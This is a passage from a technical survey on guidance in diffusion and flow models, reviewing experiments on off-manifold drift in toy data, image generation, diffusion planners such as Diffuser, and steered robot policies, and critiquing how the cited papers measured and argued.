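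Late in sampling, the estimate is accurate and the pull is strong, but few steps remain to correct a mistake. In *Probability-Conserving Flow Guidance*, Esmati, Hyung and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly classifier-free guidance expands or compresses the cloud of samples in image models. The effect was small for most of the run and rose sharply near the end. They also prove that the effect can grow without limit when the posterior covariance with the prompt differs from the covariance without it.

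Esmati and colleagues treat this as off-manifold drift, meaning departure from the density path of the model without the added guidance. The late spike shows that the last steps are sensitive to guidance, which is a reason to reduce it there. It does not by itself show that images stop resembling data, because any guidance that changes the distribution of samples must leave that path. Turning guidance off near the end can remove late oscillations and let an accurate score correct small displacements. In the two-route example, it would also let samples leave the middle if enough noise remained for them to reach either side. However, a network that makes the boundary between the routes too gradual could still leave them in the obstacle.

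## Measured departures in toy problems and image models

Measuring how far a sample has strayed from the data manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. Experimenters know this exactly for artificial data, but nobody knows it for photographs. Image studies therefore compare sets of generated and real images statistically, and a poor score can have several causes.

### Crossed lines in up to 512 dimensions

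Lee and Lee drew 12,000 points from two crossing lines in a plane and added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 perpendicular to each line. They then placed the plane at a random orientation in a space of 2, 8, 32, 128 or 512 dimensions. For each dimension they trained three networks with the same design and settings, one to predict the noise, one the velocity and one the clean sample. They used a small classifier to steer each model towards one of the lines by DPS at strength 10, with 100 sampling steps and 10,000 samples per model.

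The on-manifold rate is the share of samples whose perpendicular distance to the target line is below the 95th percentile for real data, about 0.2 here, so real data would score 95 percent. Lee and Lee measured this distance after projecting each sample back onto the original plane. They repeated the test with two half-circles in place of the lines.

| Dimension | Lines, clean data (%) | Lines, velocity (%) | Lines, noise (%) | Half-circles, clean data (%) | Half-circles, velocity (%) | Half-circles, noise (%) |
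|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 96.2 | 65.8 | 100 | 79.3 | 21.7 |
| 8 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 76.7 | 98.1 | 81.7 | 30.9 |
| 32 | 100 | 91.9 | 58.5 | 96.7 | 61.4 | 32.4 |
| 128 | 72.4 | 43.7 | 9.1 | 95.2 | 36.3 | 3.4 |
| 512 | 93.3 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 85.8 | 11.2 | 0.0 |

The ranking fits the error amplification described in the previous section, and the differences are very large. Points scattered evenly over the square that contains both lines would land within 0.2 of the target line more than 10 percent of the time. Only 0.5 percent of the noise predictor's samples did, so most of them probably ended far outside the square.

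However, Lee and Lee report no run without guidance, so we can't tell how much of the fall guidance caused. The noise predictor may well have failed at 512 dimensions even without it. Each network had 256 hidden units, and a network of that width cannot output 512 independent noise values unless the input also bypasses those units, whereas a clean-data predictor needs only the two directions of the plane.

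Lee and Lee cite an experiment by Li and He that comes closest to a control. Li and He trained identical networks on image pixels and scored ordinary generation by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The clean-data predictor scored 8.62, the velocity predictor 96.53 and the noise predictor 372.38. A noise predictor can therefore collapse in high dimensions even without an external guide.

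Dimension also explains only part of the results. A third of the noise predictor's samples missed the line even at dimension 2, where the space has no surplus directions. The clean-data predictor dropped to 72.4 percent at 128 dimensions and then recovered to 93.3 percent at 512. Lee and Lee ran each setting with only one random seed, so that dip and some of the other differences between neighbouring rows could be accidents of training.

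The rate also misses any movement out of the plane, because projecting a sample back onto the plane discards it. At 512 dimensions, this removes 510 directions. The test would therefore not detect the drift normal to a flat subspace that the previous section analysed. It measures only whether samples end up away from the line within the plane.

The guidance was also too strong for most of the sampling process. The sampler added 10 times the classifier's gradient to the velocity at every step. In Lee and Lee's time τ (0 for pure noise, 1 for clean data), the correct multiplier is (1−τ)/τ, which falls to 10 at τ ≈ 0.09 and to about 0.01 at τ = 0.99, so the last push was roughly 1,000 times too strong. The damage is limited because the classifier's gradient is small once a sample is clearly on the right side. Results at a single strength can't show how strong the guidance must be before samples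 begin to leave the line.

### Samples that fool the classifier

The same experiment shows that a classifier's label can be poor evidence that a sample resembles the data. At 128 dimensions, the classifier assigned 99.5 percent of the velocity predictor's samples to the target line, but only 43.7 percent of the samples were on it. Lee and Lee describe only one classifier per dimension, so the same classifier presumably guided the samples and evaluated them.

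Researchers call the cause adversarial gradients. A tiny change in a classifier's input can greatly change its output, and following the gradient is an efficient way to find such changes. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 196,608 values of a colour image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and treats the sum as the log-odds of "goldfinch". Shifting every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight raises the log-odds by about 20, which multiplies the odds by more than 300 million. On a scale from −1 to 1, nobody would notice the shift. A random pattern of the same size would typically change the log-odds by only 0.04, so a pattern that raises them by 20 would almost never turn up by chance, but a guided sampler follows the gradient towards such patterns at every step.

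Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a sufficiently small DPS step always reduces the guidance loss, but their proof does not cover whether the image improves. The optimisation ends with a low loss either way, as it did in the failed "indigo bird" run described earlier, so a guide cannot be used to evaluate the images it helped produce.

Evaluating images with a different network from the one that guided them is more reliable. Shen and colleagues guided images with one version of CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text, and evaluated them with a larger version to limit the number of high-scoring adversarial images. The two versions may still respond to some of the same false patterns.

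Lee and Lee tested style transfer by using one CLIP model to push images towards the style of four sets of paintings. They used a second CLIP model to measure the match and an unrelated classifier to check whether the original subject was still recognisable. With DiT, an image model that predicts noise, 89 percent of images were recognisable without style guidance. At the strongest setting only 1.5 percent were, although the images had moved closer to the target style, from a distance of 5.85 to 5.30. JiT-H, which predicts clean images, reached a similar style distance of 5.26 with 49.5 percent still recognisable. Each figure is based on 400 images. Unlike the crossed-lines test, this one has an unguided control, and strong guidance clearly caused the drop in recognisability.

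### How earlier papers checked their samples

Lee and Lee surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods from 2022 to 2025 and concluded that 15 share this blind spot. They counted only whether a paper reports Precision or Recall, the two measures in the survey that they regard as sensitive to the manifold, and these 15 report neither. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, as judged by features from a neural network. Recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones, so it falls when the generator produces too little variety.

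The two exceptions both work through the diffusion network's attention layers and need no external guide. So none of the papers on surveyed methods that use an external guide, including *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion*, reports either measure.

Eleven of the 17 papers report FID, which provides some check because it responds to distorted images. But most papers computed such scores from only 1,000 to 2,048 images, too few to compare methods reliably. Lee and Lee also rate at least four papers as having a high risk of circular evaluation. One of them, FreeDoM, used the same networks to guide and score its images.

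Lee and Lee add that none of the 17 combines manifold-sensitive measures with a sweep over guidance strengths. Their table contradicts this, since it lists Precision, Recall and a sweep for both exceptions. The criticism holds for the methods with an external guide, where testing only one strength can miss the point at which images begin to degrade.

### Birds and the distance between sets of images

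To compute FID, one passes the real and the generated images through an image-recognition network and fits a Gaussian to each set of features. With means μ_1 and μ_2 and covariances Σ_1 and Σ_2,

FID = ‖μ_1 − μ_2‖² + tr(Σ_1 + Σ_2 − 2(Σ_1Σ_2)^(1/2))

FID is zero when the Gaussians fitted to the features of the real and generated images coincide. It compares whole sets, so it can't show which images are off the manifold. It can also rise either because the images are distorted or because they are flawless but too alike.

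FID also depends on which real images are used for comparison. If a guide successfully turns a varied set of pictures into goldfinches, FID against ImageNet gets worse because the set has become less like ImageNet as a whole. Lee and Lee therefore compare guided birds with real birds, and call the result Child FID. They pool all the generated birds and compare them with about 90,000 photographs covering 525 species, although at one point they describe the score as a comparison within each species. Because the birds are pooled, swapping the species labels of the generated images would not change the score. Even perfect pictures would not score zero, because the experiment requested only 143 of the 525 species.

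The 143 species belong to 30 of ImageNet's bird classes. Classifier-free guidance selected the broad class, and DPS then steered each image towards one species using a classifier for clean photographs. Lee and Lee used a different classifier to judge the species. They generated 64 images per species, or 9,152 for each model and guidance strength.

They compared publicly available image models. DiT and SiT work in a latent space, a compressed representation that a decoder turns into pixels, while PixelFlow and JiT-H work on pixels directly.

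| Model | Predicts | Space | Child FID, no species guidance | Child FID at about 26.6% accuracy | Child FID, strongest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | noise | latent | 42.8 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| SiT | velocity | latent | 41.6 | 34.7 | 34.9 |
| PixelFlow | velocity | pixels | 44.1 | not reached | 47.7 |
| JiT-H | clean data | pixels | 41.0 | 32.9 | 31.4 |

The accuracy of 26.6 percent at the matched level is low, since nearly three quarters of the images still did not pass as the requested bird. A model that ignored the requested species would score 30/143, or 21 percent, if every image showed one of the listed species from the right class and the judge made no mistakes. The models scored about 14 percent before species guidance.

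At that level JiT-H beats DiT by about 5 points, but it was already 1.8 points ahead before DPS began. Guidance brought both models closer to the real birds, DiT by 4.7 points and JiT-H by 8.1. Lee and Lee interpret the 5-point gap as manifold damage that accuracy alone would miss, but these results are evidence only that guidance helped DiT less, not that it pushed DiT's images off the manifold.

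PixelFlow is the clearest case of harm. Its score improved from 44.1 without species guidance to 36.2 under moderate guidance, then worsened to 47.7 under the strongest guidance. Its accuracy fell from 20.5 to 18.1 percent over the guided settings, so the strongest guidance produced less realistic sets of images and fewer of the requested birds.

Lee and Lee say that JiT-H's score keeps improving throughout the sweep, but their full results include one stronger setting, where it worsens from 30.6 to 31.4. Of the six models they tested, only DiT was still improving at the end of its sweep. They also derive that a clean-data predictor should tolerate about 20 times as much guidance as a noise predictor, and find the observed ratio of 16 broadly consistent with this. That ratio compares a guidance strength of 8 for JiT-H with 0.5 for DiT. DiT had not yet reached its best score at 0.5, so that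 strength doesn't mark the point where its samples leave the manifold.

Precision and Recall suggest a different kind of damage. As in the two-cluster test of DPS, the main failure seems to be producing some plausible results too often and others too rarely. Precision is the measure closest to a test of whether individual images look real, and on it DiT, the noise predictor, was at least as good as the JiT models. DiT had the highest Precision of any model, at 0.24, and still had 0.19 under its strongest guidance, while the JiT models stayed between about 0.17 and 0.19. But DiT's Recall never exceeded about 0.49, compared with 0.59 for JiT-H. The sample images fit this reading, since many of DiT's birds share the same pose and dark background under strong guidance.

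### The differences between the image models

DiT and JiT-H differ in more than what they predict. JiT-H has 953 million parameters and works with 196,608 pixel values, while DiT has 675 million, plus a decoder, and works with 4,096 latent values. They also use different samplers and classifier-free guidance scales. For DiT, the species gradient has to pass back through the decoder, which may distort it.

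Lee and Lee reply that these differences follow from the choice of prediction target. Noise prediction works so badly on raw pixels that developers had to move it to a latent space, and a noise-predicting JiT would perform too poorly to test. That explains why there is no fully controlled comparison of large image models, but it doesn't separate the effect of the target from that of the decoder.

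The narrower comparisons are more convincing. DiT and SiT share an architecture, size, training data and latent space, and SiT is 3.4 points better at matched accuracy, although the match isn't perfect because DiT used a random sampler and SiT a deterministic one. Among the pixel models, JiT-H degrades much less than PixelFlow under strong guidance. The smallest JiT has only 131 million parameters and reaches a best score of 31.3, compared with 36.7 for DiT, so greater size cannot explain JiT's advantage. The ranking was the same with two other guidance methods and on 34 species of butterfly.

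The prediction target probably matters, but its effect depends on the task and on the rest of the model. In image restoration, where the task was to sharpen blurred photographs, the best perceptual error (LPIPS, where lower is better) was 0.21 for the JiT models, 0.25 for PixelFlow, 0.34 for SiT and 0.38 for DiT. PixelFlow and SiT both predict velocity, so the gap between them must come from something else, possibly the latent space. In the earlier test on birds, SiT did better than PixelFlow.

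### Classifier-free guidance without a separate guide

Off-manifold samples are also a common complaint about classifier-free guidance, which most text-to-image systems use. Here no external classifier exists for the sampler to fool. The diffusion network makes one prediction u without the prompt and another, c, with it, and the sampler uses

u + ω(c − u) = ωc − (ω − 1)u

Besides the bias from scaling, this formula can magnify the network's own errors. If the errors in u and c are independent and equally large, the combined error is √(ω² + (ω−1)²) times as large as either, or about 9 times at ω = 7 and 21 times at ω = 15. If the two errors are identical, the combined error is the same size as either one. Real errors presumably fall between these cases, since the same network makes both predictions.

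For the spiral data described earlier, Jia and colleagues plot the distance from the manifold directly. It grows under classifier-free guidance and stays smaller under two corrected versions. The paper gives no numerical distances and does not describe the experimental setup, so the plot illustrates the mechanism but does not establish how often it occurs.

Esmati and colleagues made better-controlled measurements on images. They changed only the guidance scale, generated 5,000 images per setting from captions of real photographs, and repeated everything with five random seeds. Raising the scale from 7 to 15 increased FID from 32.6 to 39.2 for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 35.6 to 52.7 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.6, so chance cannot explain either change. Average colour saturation also rose, from 0.51 to 0.58 for Stable Diffusion 3 and from 0.52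 to 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 3.5, which matches the garish colours that users report at high scales.

Guidance did much less harm in Jia and colleagues' sweep on another model, SD-XL, where FID was 29.1 at a scale of 1, 26.1 at 5 and 26.3 at 15. At a scale of 1 the formula reduces to c, so scaling introduces no error, yet FID was worst there. A moderate amount of inexact guidance can evidently bring images closer to real ones, perhaps because it compensates for faults in the learned score.

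These figures need some caution because Jia and colleagues report two different FIDs for a scale of 15, 22.29 in their main comparison and 26.29 in their sweep. The sweep used fewer images, which tends to raise FID. But the FID of one of their corrected methods also differs by exactly 4.00 between the two experiments, which would be a strange coincidence if the number of images were the only cause.

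A rise in FID under classifier-free guidance may also reflect lost variety. With DiT at a scale of 4, Jia and colleagues report an FID of 19.1, Precision of 0.92 and Recall of 0.35. Their best correction reduces FID to 8.8 and raises Recall to 0.58, while Precision barely changes, at 0.91. Judged by Precision, the original images were already about as realistic as the corrected ones, and most of the improvement came from covering more of the data.

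## Infeasible plans from guided diffusion planners

A simulator can check whether a robot could carry out a plan, so plans allow a clearer test than photographs do. Diffusion planners often fail this test, but several of the best-documented failures happened without any reward gradient, so inexact reward guidance can't explain them all.

### How Diffuser makes a plan

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced Diffuser as an alternative to planners that predict one step at a time and accumulate errors. Each sample is a whole plan, laid out as a table in which each column holds the state and action for one time step. Diffuser denoises all the columns together. Each denoising step relates a column only to nearby ones, but repeating the step many times makes the whole plan coherent.

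A second network, the return network, learns to predict a plan's total reward from a noisy version of the plan. When the aim is a high reward, the procedure is:

1. Observe the current state and fill the table with random noise.
2. Compute the mean of the next, slightly less noisy plan.
3. Take the return network's gradient at that mean, multiply it by the step's noise variance and the guidance scale, and add the result to the mean.
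4. Add fresh noise, then overwrite the first state in the table with the observed one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no noise is left.
6. Carry out only the first action, observe the new state and start again.

Janner and colleagues used this procedure to plan for simulated robots that run or hop. Each plan covered 32 time steps and took 20 denoising steps to generate. They set the guidance scale to 0.1 for every dataset except one, where they reduced it to 0.0001.

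In mazes, where the only reward is at the goal, Diffuser doesn't use the return network. It overwrites the first and last states after every denoising step, and the diffusion network fills in the route between them, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. The agent then follows the plan without replanning.

### Why plans are easy to spoil

One impossible step can ruin a route, whereas an image with one wrong pixel is still usable. If each step has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being impossible, a 32-step plan has about a 3 percent chance of containing an impossible step. For a 384-step plan, the length Janner and colleagues used in their largest maze, the chance is about 32 percent. The running robots limit the damage by replanning after every action, but the maze agent does not.

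Longer plans also have more dimensions. A plan for HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, has 23 numbers per step and 736 in total, while a 384-step maze plan has 2,304. When Janner and colleagues shortened HalfCheetah plans to 4 steps, they had to cut the guidance scale from 0.1 to 0.001. If guidance became less accurate with dimension, as Lee and Choi's flawed √d bound suggests, one might expect longer plans to need gentler guidance, not shorter ones. A shorter plan may concentrate the gradient on fewer numbers, so this result doesn't show that long plans get better guidance, but it doesn't support the bound either.

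High rewards cause a different problem because they are often rare in the training data. Suppose one training plan in 1,000 earns a reward of 10 and the rest earn nothing. After reweighting by exp J, high-reward plans should make up 96 percent of the samples. Both networks then have to be accurate in a region where they saw very little data.

Janner and colleagues designed Diffuser partly because conventional optimisers exploit errors in a learned model of the environment and so produce plans that resemble adversarial examples. Guidance can exploit errors in the return network in the same way, as it did with the image classifiers in the previous section.

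A plan can leave the data manifold and still be feasible. In one demonstration, Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser only on straight routes, and it produced V-shaped routes by joining two lines where they crossed. An agent could follow these routes even though none had appeared in training. A plan can also be infeasible while staying very close to a real route, for example if it passes through the corner of a wall.

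### How often maze routes cross walls

Lee and Choi measured wall crossings with what they call the artifact ratio. In the largest maze, Maze2D-Large, Diffuser's ratio was 0.50 with 10 sampled plans, 0.62 with 20 and 0.66 with 30.

According to the main text, Lee and Choi chose random pairs of start and goal, and counted a pair as a failure if at least one of its plans crossed a wall. The ratio of 0.66 therefore doesn't mean that two thirds of the plans were infeasible. A figure caption does define the ratio as the fraction of trajectories that pass through walls, but that fraction should not rise steadily as more plans are drawn from the same planner, and the reported ratio does.

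The plans that cross walls must cluster on certain pairs. If every plan had the same independent chance p of crossing a wall, 1 − (1−p)^10 = 0.50 would give p = 6.7 percent, which predicts ratios of 0.75 at 20 plans and 0.875 at 30, well above the observed values. A model in which 34 percent of pairs never fail, and each plan for the other pairs fails 13.3 percent of the time, comes much closer.

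| Plans per pair | Observed ratio | Equal risk for all pairs | Some pairs safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.66 | 0.875 | 0.65 |

Under the second model, 8.8 percent of all plans cross a wall, but the three ratios don't determine this rate. They also fit a model in which 14 percent of pairs always fail, 54 percent fail on 10.4 percent of plans and the rest never fail, which gives an average of about 20 percent. Clustering can only raise the average above 6.7 percent, because it confines the same number of bad plans to fewer pairs. A user who draws one plan for a random pair should therefore expect a failure rate of at least about 7 percent, and possibly much higher. Drawing another plan may not help if the pair is hard.

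### Whether reward guidance causes the failures

The wall crossings are weak evidence against reward guidance because the return network's gradient almost certainly did not affect those plans. The maze planner had only a start and a goal, and Janner and colleagues' released code keeps this method separate from the reward-guided planner. Lee and Choi also list the guidance scales they tried for the running robots and for a harder maze task with a walking robot, but none for Maze2D.

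Fixing the start and goal can still introduce an error of its own. Diffuser overwrites the end states with their clean values even while the rest of the plan is noisy. A network trained on plans with noise in every state would denoise the clean goal as if it were noisy. At α_t = 0.5, for example, it would treat a goal value of c as a noisy measurement of 1.41c, with an uncertainty of 1 in a maze that runs from −1 to 1. The middle of the plan would then lead towards a range of possible goals. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* (Jeon, Min and Park, 2025) describes diffusion planners as trained with fixed start and end states. A network trained that way learns the correct conditional score, so this error disappears.

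Diffusion planners can produce infeasible robot-arm plans even without guidance toward a goal or reward. Janner and colleagues trained Diffuser on demonstrations of block stacking and used no guide when sampling plans to build a tall tower. In *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2023) later found impossible motions in plans for this task. In some plans, the arm jumped instantly from its initial position, grasped a block beneath others, or switched to a different block while holding one.

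Diffuser scored 58.7 out of 100 on this unguided task in Janner and colleagues' tests. On two guided tasks, it scored 45.6 for stacking blocks in a given order and 58.9 for rearranging them. Diffuser therefore often falls short even without guidance, but these scores can't isolate the effect of guidance because the tasks differ in difficulty.

In 2023, Lee and colleagues attributed infeasible plans to an inaccurately learned score. This explanation fits both the maze failures and the unguided stacking failures. In 2025, two of them, Lee and Choi, named inaccurate guidance as the primary cause. Neither paper tests one explanation against the other. *Cold Diffusion on the Replay Buffer* (2023) treats feasibility as a problem for planners that fix only the start and the goal, which is another sign that the concern doesn't depend on reward gradients.

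Two of Lee and Choi's maze experiments come close to comparing planning with and without guidance. In the first, they added a gradient that pushes plans towards rarely visited regions. The pictures show better coverage of the maze but also more routes through walls. Lee and Choi give no counts, so the experiment shows that guidance can add infeasible plans, but not how often.

In the second experiment, Lee and Choi represented the walls as rows of spheres and added a gradient that pushes routes away from them. The artifact ratio fell only slightly, to 0.49, 0.54 and 0.61. Lee and Choi attributed the small improvement to the awkward shape of the constraints. The gradient didn't increase wall crossings, though, so the effect of guidance depends on which way it pushes the routes.

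The running and hopping robots are a better test of reward guidance because Diffuser uses the return network for them. For each planned step, Lee and Choi ran the simulator from the planned state and action, then measured the squared distance between the resulting state and the next state in the plan.

| Robot | Medium-expert data | Medium data | Medium-replay data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.363 | 0.352 | 0.710 |
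| Hopper | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.049 |
| Walker2d | 0.391 | 0.395 | 0.829 |

The medium data come from an agent trained to about a third of expert performance, and the medium-expert data add an equal amount of expert behaviour. The medium-replay data contain everything an agent did while learning to reach the medium level. For all three robots, the error on the medium-replay data is about twice the error on the medium data. The training data evidently affect the error strongly, but they influence both the score and the return network, so this comparison can't separate their contributions.

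The Hopper results are weak evidence about how guidance scale affects errors. Janner and colleagues used a scale of 0.0001 on the medium-expert data and 0.1 on the medium data. If Lee and Choi used similar values, their planner made slightly larger errors with the much smaller scale. But they tuned their scales between 0.0001 and 0.3 and don't say which value they used for each dataset.

Lee and Choi report no run with the guidance scale set to zero, though it would be simple to do with the same networks and starting states and no return gradient. They do show that projecting guided samples towards training plans reduces the errors in the table by 8 to 39 percent, but projection would correct mistakes in the score as well as those caused by guidance.

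### Detecting infeasible plans by restoring them

Lee and colleagues proposed a way to recognise bad plans without knowing where the walls are. They add noise to a finished plan, let the diffusion model remove it, and measure how far the plan has moved. The restoration gap is the average of this distance over many draws of noise:

gap(x) = E‖x − restore(x + σε)‖

The diffusion model should return a feasible plan nearly unchanged, because it learned from similar plans. It should noticeably change a route that goes through a wall.

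The method depends on the amount of noise, as the earlier example of two routes around an obstacle shows. The valid routes are at h = +1 and h = −1, and a bad plan goes through the middle at h = 0. Noising and denoising moves the bad plan to one of the valid routes, so its gap is always 1. A valid plan at h = +1 has a gap of 0 if it returns to its own side and 2 if it switches. With σ = 0.5 it rarely switches, so its average gap is about 0.07.

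Lee and colleagues set the noise level to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If that means nine tenths of the way through Diffuser's cosine schedule, σ is about 6.4. With that much noise on a single coordinate, the valid plan switches sides almost half the time, and its average gap rises to 0.98, nearly the same as the bad plan's. The problem is smaller for long routes, because the denoiser can average the noise over all the time steps where the two routes differ. With 100 such steps, the valid plan's gap drops to about 17 percent of the bad plan's.

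A feasible but unusual route may still have a large gap, because denoising tends to turn it into a more common one. This could explain why, when Lee and Choi tested the method in 2025, it removed many wall crossings but the remaining routes clustered along fewer paths.

Lee and colleagues also offer a guarantee. They assume that the score has length at most C at every feasible plan and at least C + Δ at every infeasible one. If

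Δ ≥ (2√d + 2√(d + 2√(d log(1/δ)) + 2 log(1/δ))) / σ

then, they state, any threshold at or above a certain value keeps the rates of false alarms and missed failures at 2δ or less. The last part can't be right as written, because a high enough threshold would never flag anything.

The proof also has a gap in its treatment of missed failures. It relies on the plan moving far whenever the score has a large magnitude throughout the restoration, but movements in different directions can cancel. It also applies the assumption about clean plans to the noisy plans produced during restoration.

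Even with a repaired proof, the condition would be too strict for the setting Lee and colleagues recommend. It requires Δ to exceed 4√d/σ. Their forward process adds noise without shrinking the plan, so by Tweedie's formula the exact score is (E[x_0 | x] − x)/σ². If every number in a plan lies between −1 and 1, the score's length is at most 2√d/σ², so the condition can hold only when σ is below one half. More noise makes the condition harder to meet, because the longest possible score shrinks like 1/σ², faster than the required Δ, which shrinks like 1/σ. Lee and colleagues conclude from the shrinking Δ that more noise makes the condition easier to meet.

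The experiments support the method better than the theory does. Among Diffuser's plans for the largest maze, those that crossed walls tended to have larger restoration gaps. The gap separated them from valid plans more clearly than did a network trained to tell real plans from generated ones, or two scores that compare a plan with real data. Plans with the largest gaps also performed worst. The gap was most strongly linked to performance at a noise level of 0.9, although at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 it still worked better than the two data-based scores. But Lee and colleagues show the distributions and give no error rates for any threshold, and they checked detection against known failures only in the maze.

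### Using the gap to guide the planner

Computing the gap takes several denoising runs for each plan. Lee and colleagues therefore train a network to predict the gap from a noisy plan, and subtract the gradient of the predicted gap from the reward gradient during sampling. This network is a second guide, also trained by squared error.

The new guide can also steer the sampler towards bad plans. In the largest maze, performance fell as Lee and colleagues increased the planning budget, which they attribute to adversarial plans that exploit errors in the predictor. To prevent this, they penalise abrupt changes from one time step to the next in how much each step contributes to the predicted gap. The planner did better with the penalty at every strength they tried. This is some of the clearest evidence that following a learned gradient can make plans worse, although the gradient here came from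 the guide meant to improve them.

Scores are scaled so that a reference expert gets 100. In the largest maze, gap guidance raised Diffuser's average score from 123.5 to 135.4, and adding the penalty raised it to 143.9. In the smallest maze, the score barely changed, at 108.6 without the two methods and 109.5 with both. On unguided block stacking, using both raised the score from 53.3 to 65.3.

Diffuser's average score of 123.5 can include many poor runs. The standard error is 2.0 over 1,000 runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 63 between runs. Some of that spread must come from easier and harder starting positions, but an average above 100 doesn't mean that the planner is reliable.

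The improvement for the running and hopping robots depends on which Diffuser score is used as the baseline. Lee and colleagues report an average of 75.3 for Diffuser and 81.2 for their own method without the penalty. Janner and colleagues report 77.5 for Diffuser, and against that baseline the gain falls from 5.9 points to 3.7. On Hopper's medium data, the gain falls from 24 points to about 8.

### Subgoals inside walls

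Long plans are hard to get right, so some planners break them into parts. In Hierarchical Diffuser, a high-level diffusion model chooses a series of subgoals, and a low-level model then plans the short stretches between them. Lee and Choi tested it on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot with eight joints has to walk through a maze and earns a reward only at the end. Each state consists of 29 numbers and each action of 8.

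Dividing the planning this way raised the average success rate across four versions of the task from 13.3 percent for Diffuser to 55.3 percent for Hierarchical Diffuser. But many of the remaining high-level plans were infeasible. In Lee and Choi's sample of 20 plans, subgoals frequently led through the maze walls. The low-level planner can't repair such a plan, because it has to end its stretch at the subgoal it receives.

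The spacing of the subgoals may make this failure more likely. The high-level model keeps only every fifteenth time step, so two consecutive subgoals can lie in open space on opposite sides of a thin wall and be no farther apart than usual. The high-level plan contains no intermediate states that would show that the path between them crosses a wall.

These tests don't isolate the effect of guidance either. Lee and Choi tried guidance scales of up to 5.0 on AntMaze but don't report results for an unguided Hierarchical Diffuser. The success rate also doesn't separate infeasible plans from other failures, since the robot can follow a valid route badly or run out of time.

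### Goals added after training

Users may also ask a trained planner to do a task that its training didn't cover. Jeon and colleagues tested this by placing gold in a maze, away from the shortest route, and requiring the agent to collect it before reaching the final goal. Guided Diffuser scored 10.1 in the medium maze and 4.3 in the large one, compared with 39.8 and 47.6 for their proposed search method. Jeon and colleagues show that adding an intermediate goal can produce infeasible routes as well as poor ones, but a low score doesn't prove that a plan was infeasible, because a valid route can also miss the gold.

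Part of the trouble is the guide itself. The agent needs to be near the gold only once, so the true objective depends on the smallest distance between the route and the gold. The guide used for the gradient adds up the distances at all time steps instead:

J = −Σ_i ‖s_i − s_gold‖

The gradient of J pulls every state towards the gold with the same strength at any distance. Exact guidance for this J would also distort the whole route, because J rewards staying near the gold throughout. The agent misses the gold if the guidance scale is too low, but a scale that is too high can drag other parts of the route through walls. Jeon and colleagues found that the best scale changes with the distance between the gold and the shortest route, so users can't choose one value in advance.

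They also try to explain in theory why samples leave the manifold. Their guide has two peaks, a narrow one on the flat subspace that contains the data and a broad one away from it. They claim that ordinary guided sampling, which starts from pure noise, converges to the broad peak and so ends off the subspace. But the slope of a smooth peak of height 1 and width σ_2 never exceeds about 0.61/σ_2. As shown earlier, guidance with a bounded slope can't keep a finished sample off a flat subspace if the score is exact, the steps are small and the guidance scale is fixed. Samples can therefore end off the subspace only if the score is inaccurate, the steps are too large or the guidance grows near the end of sampling.

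For a robot-arm test, Jeon and colleagues trained Diffuser on demonstrations of block stacking, then guided it with the distance between each block and its target. It scored 51.5 when the targets formed a stack and 21.3 when each block had a separate place. Both tasks used the same form of guide and one plan per trial, so the score probably dropped because separate places are further from the demonstrations. The competing methods could choose among 6 to 24 plans per trial, so comparisons with them overstate Diffuser's weakness.

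## Reliability in robot control, driving, medical imaging and molecular design

Developers use guidance to steer physical robots, generate dangerous traffic scenarios for testing driving software, reconstruct medical scans and design drug molecules. Failures in these uses can be more serious than in a simulation, where an agent that plans a route through a wall only loses points. Checking that samples resemble the training data catches some serious failures but misses others.

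### Steering robots while they work

A diffusion policy learns from demonstrations to generate a robot's next few movements by denoising, based on images from the robot's cameras. A user can later apply guidance to change what the robot does, such as which drawer it opens, without retraining the policy.

Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, tested six ways of using a person's input to change sampling. They measured both how closely the robot followed the user and how often its plans met physical constraints such as avoiding collisions. Methods that followed the user more closely tended to violate more constraints and fail more tasks. Repeating each denoising step several times gave the best compromise, since the score can then pull the movement back towards what the policy learned more often. *Fisher-Preserving Guidance* describes a similar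 problem in robot navigation, where guided routes become unreliable once they drift off the training manifold.

*DynaGuide* (Du and Song, 2025) guides a robot's movements by predicting their outcomes. A network takes the current camera image and a proposed movement, predicts features of the final image, and compares them with images of outcomes the user wants or wants to avoid. According to Du and Song, a high guidance scale makes movements jerky or even incoherent because it pushes the sample into regions where the policy predicts the noise badly, and those errors build up over later steps. Chung and colleagues suspected the same mechanism for images.

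The guide also has an averaging error like that of DPS. Du and Song train the outcome network with squared error on noisy movements, so early in sampling it predicts an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a movement either opens a drawer or leaves it shut, the two outcomes are 1 unit apart, and J is minus ten times the squared distance from the open outcome. The guidance is five times too weak when the chance of success is 1 percent, and five times too strong when it is 50 percent.

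In a simulated scene with drawers, switches and buttons, Du and Song's robot performed the requested behaviour in 70 percent of trials on average, 8.7 times as often as without guidance. The success rate doesn't measure safety, because a trial counts as a failure whether the arm harmlessly opens the wrong drawer or jams the right one.

More recent work steers general-purpose robot models such as π0.5. *TouchGuide* (2026) takes its gradient from a network that evaluates contact using touch sensors, and applies it only in the last denoising steps. The policy therefore determines the overall movement before guidance begins, but few steps remain to correct a guidance error. *VG-Steer* (2026) guides sampling with distances between objects, copied from a similar demonstration. *RoboPrompt* (2026) turns a drawn line or a target point into a rough movement, which the policy then refines by denoising,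 without a guide's gradient.

*VLS* (2026) steers robots in scenes unlike any in the demonstrations. In these scenes, the guide has to supply information that the policy lacks, so keeping movements close to the training data may prevent the robot from doing the task.

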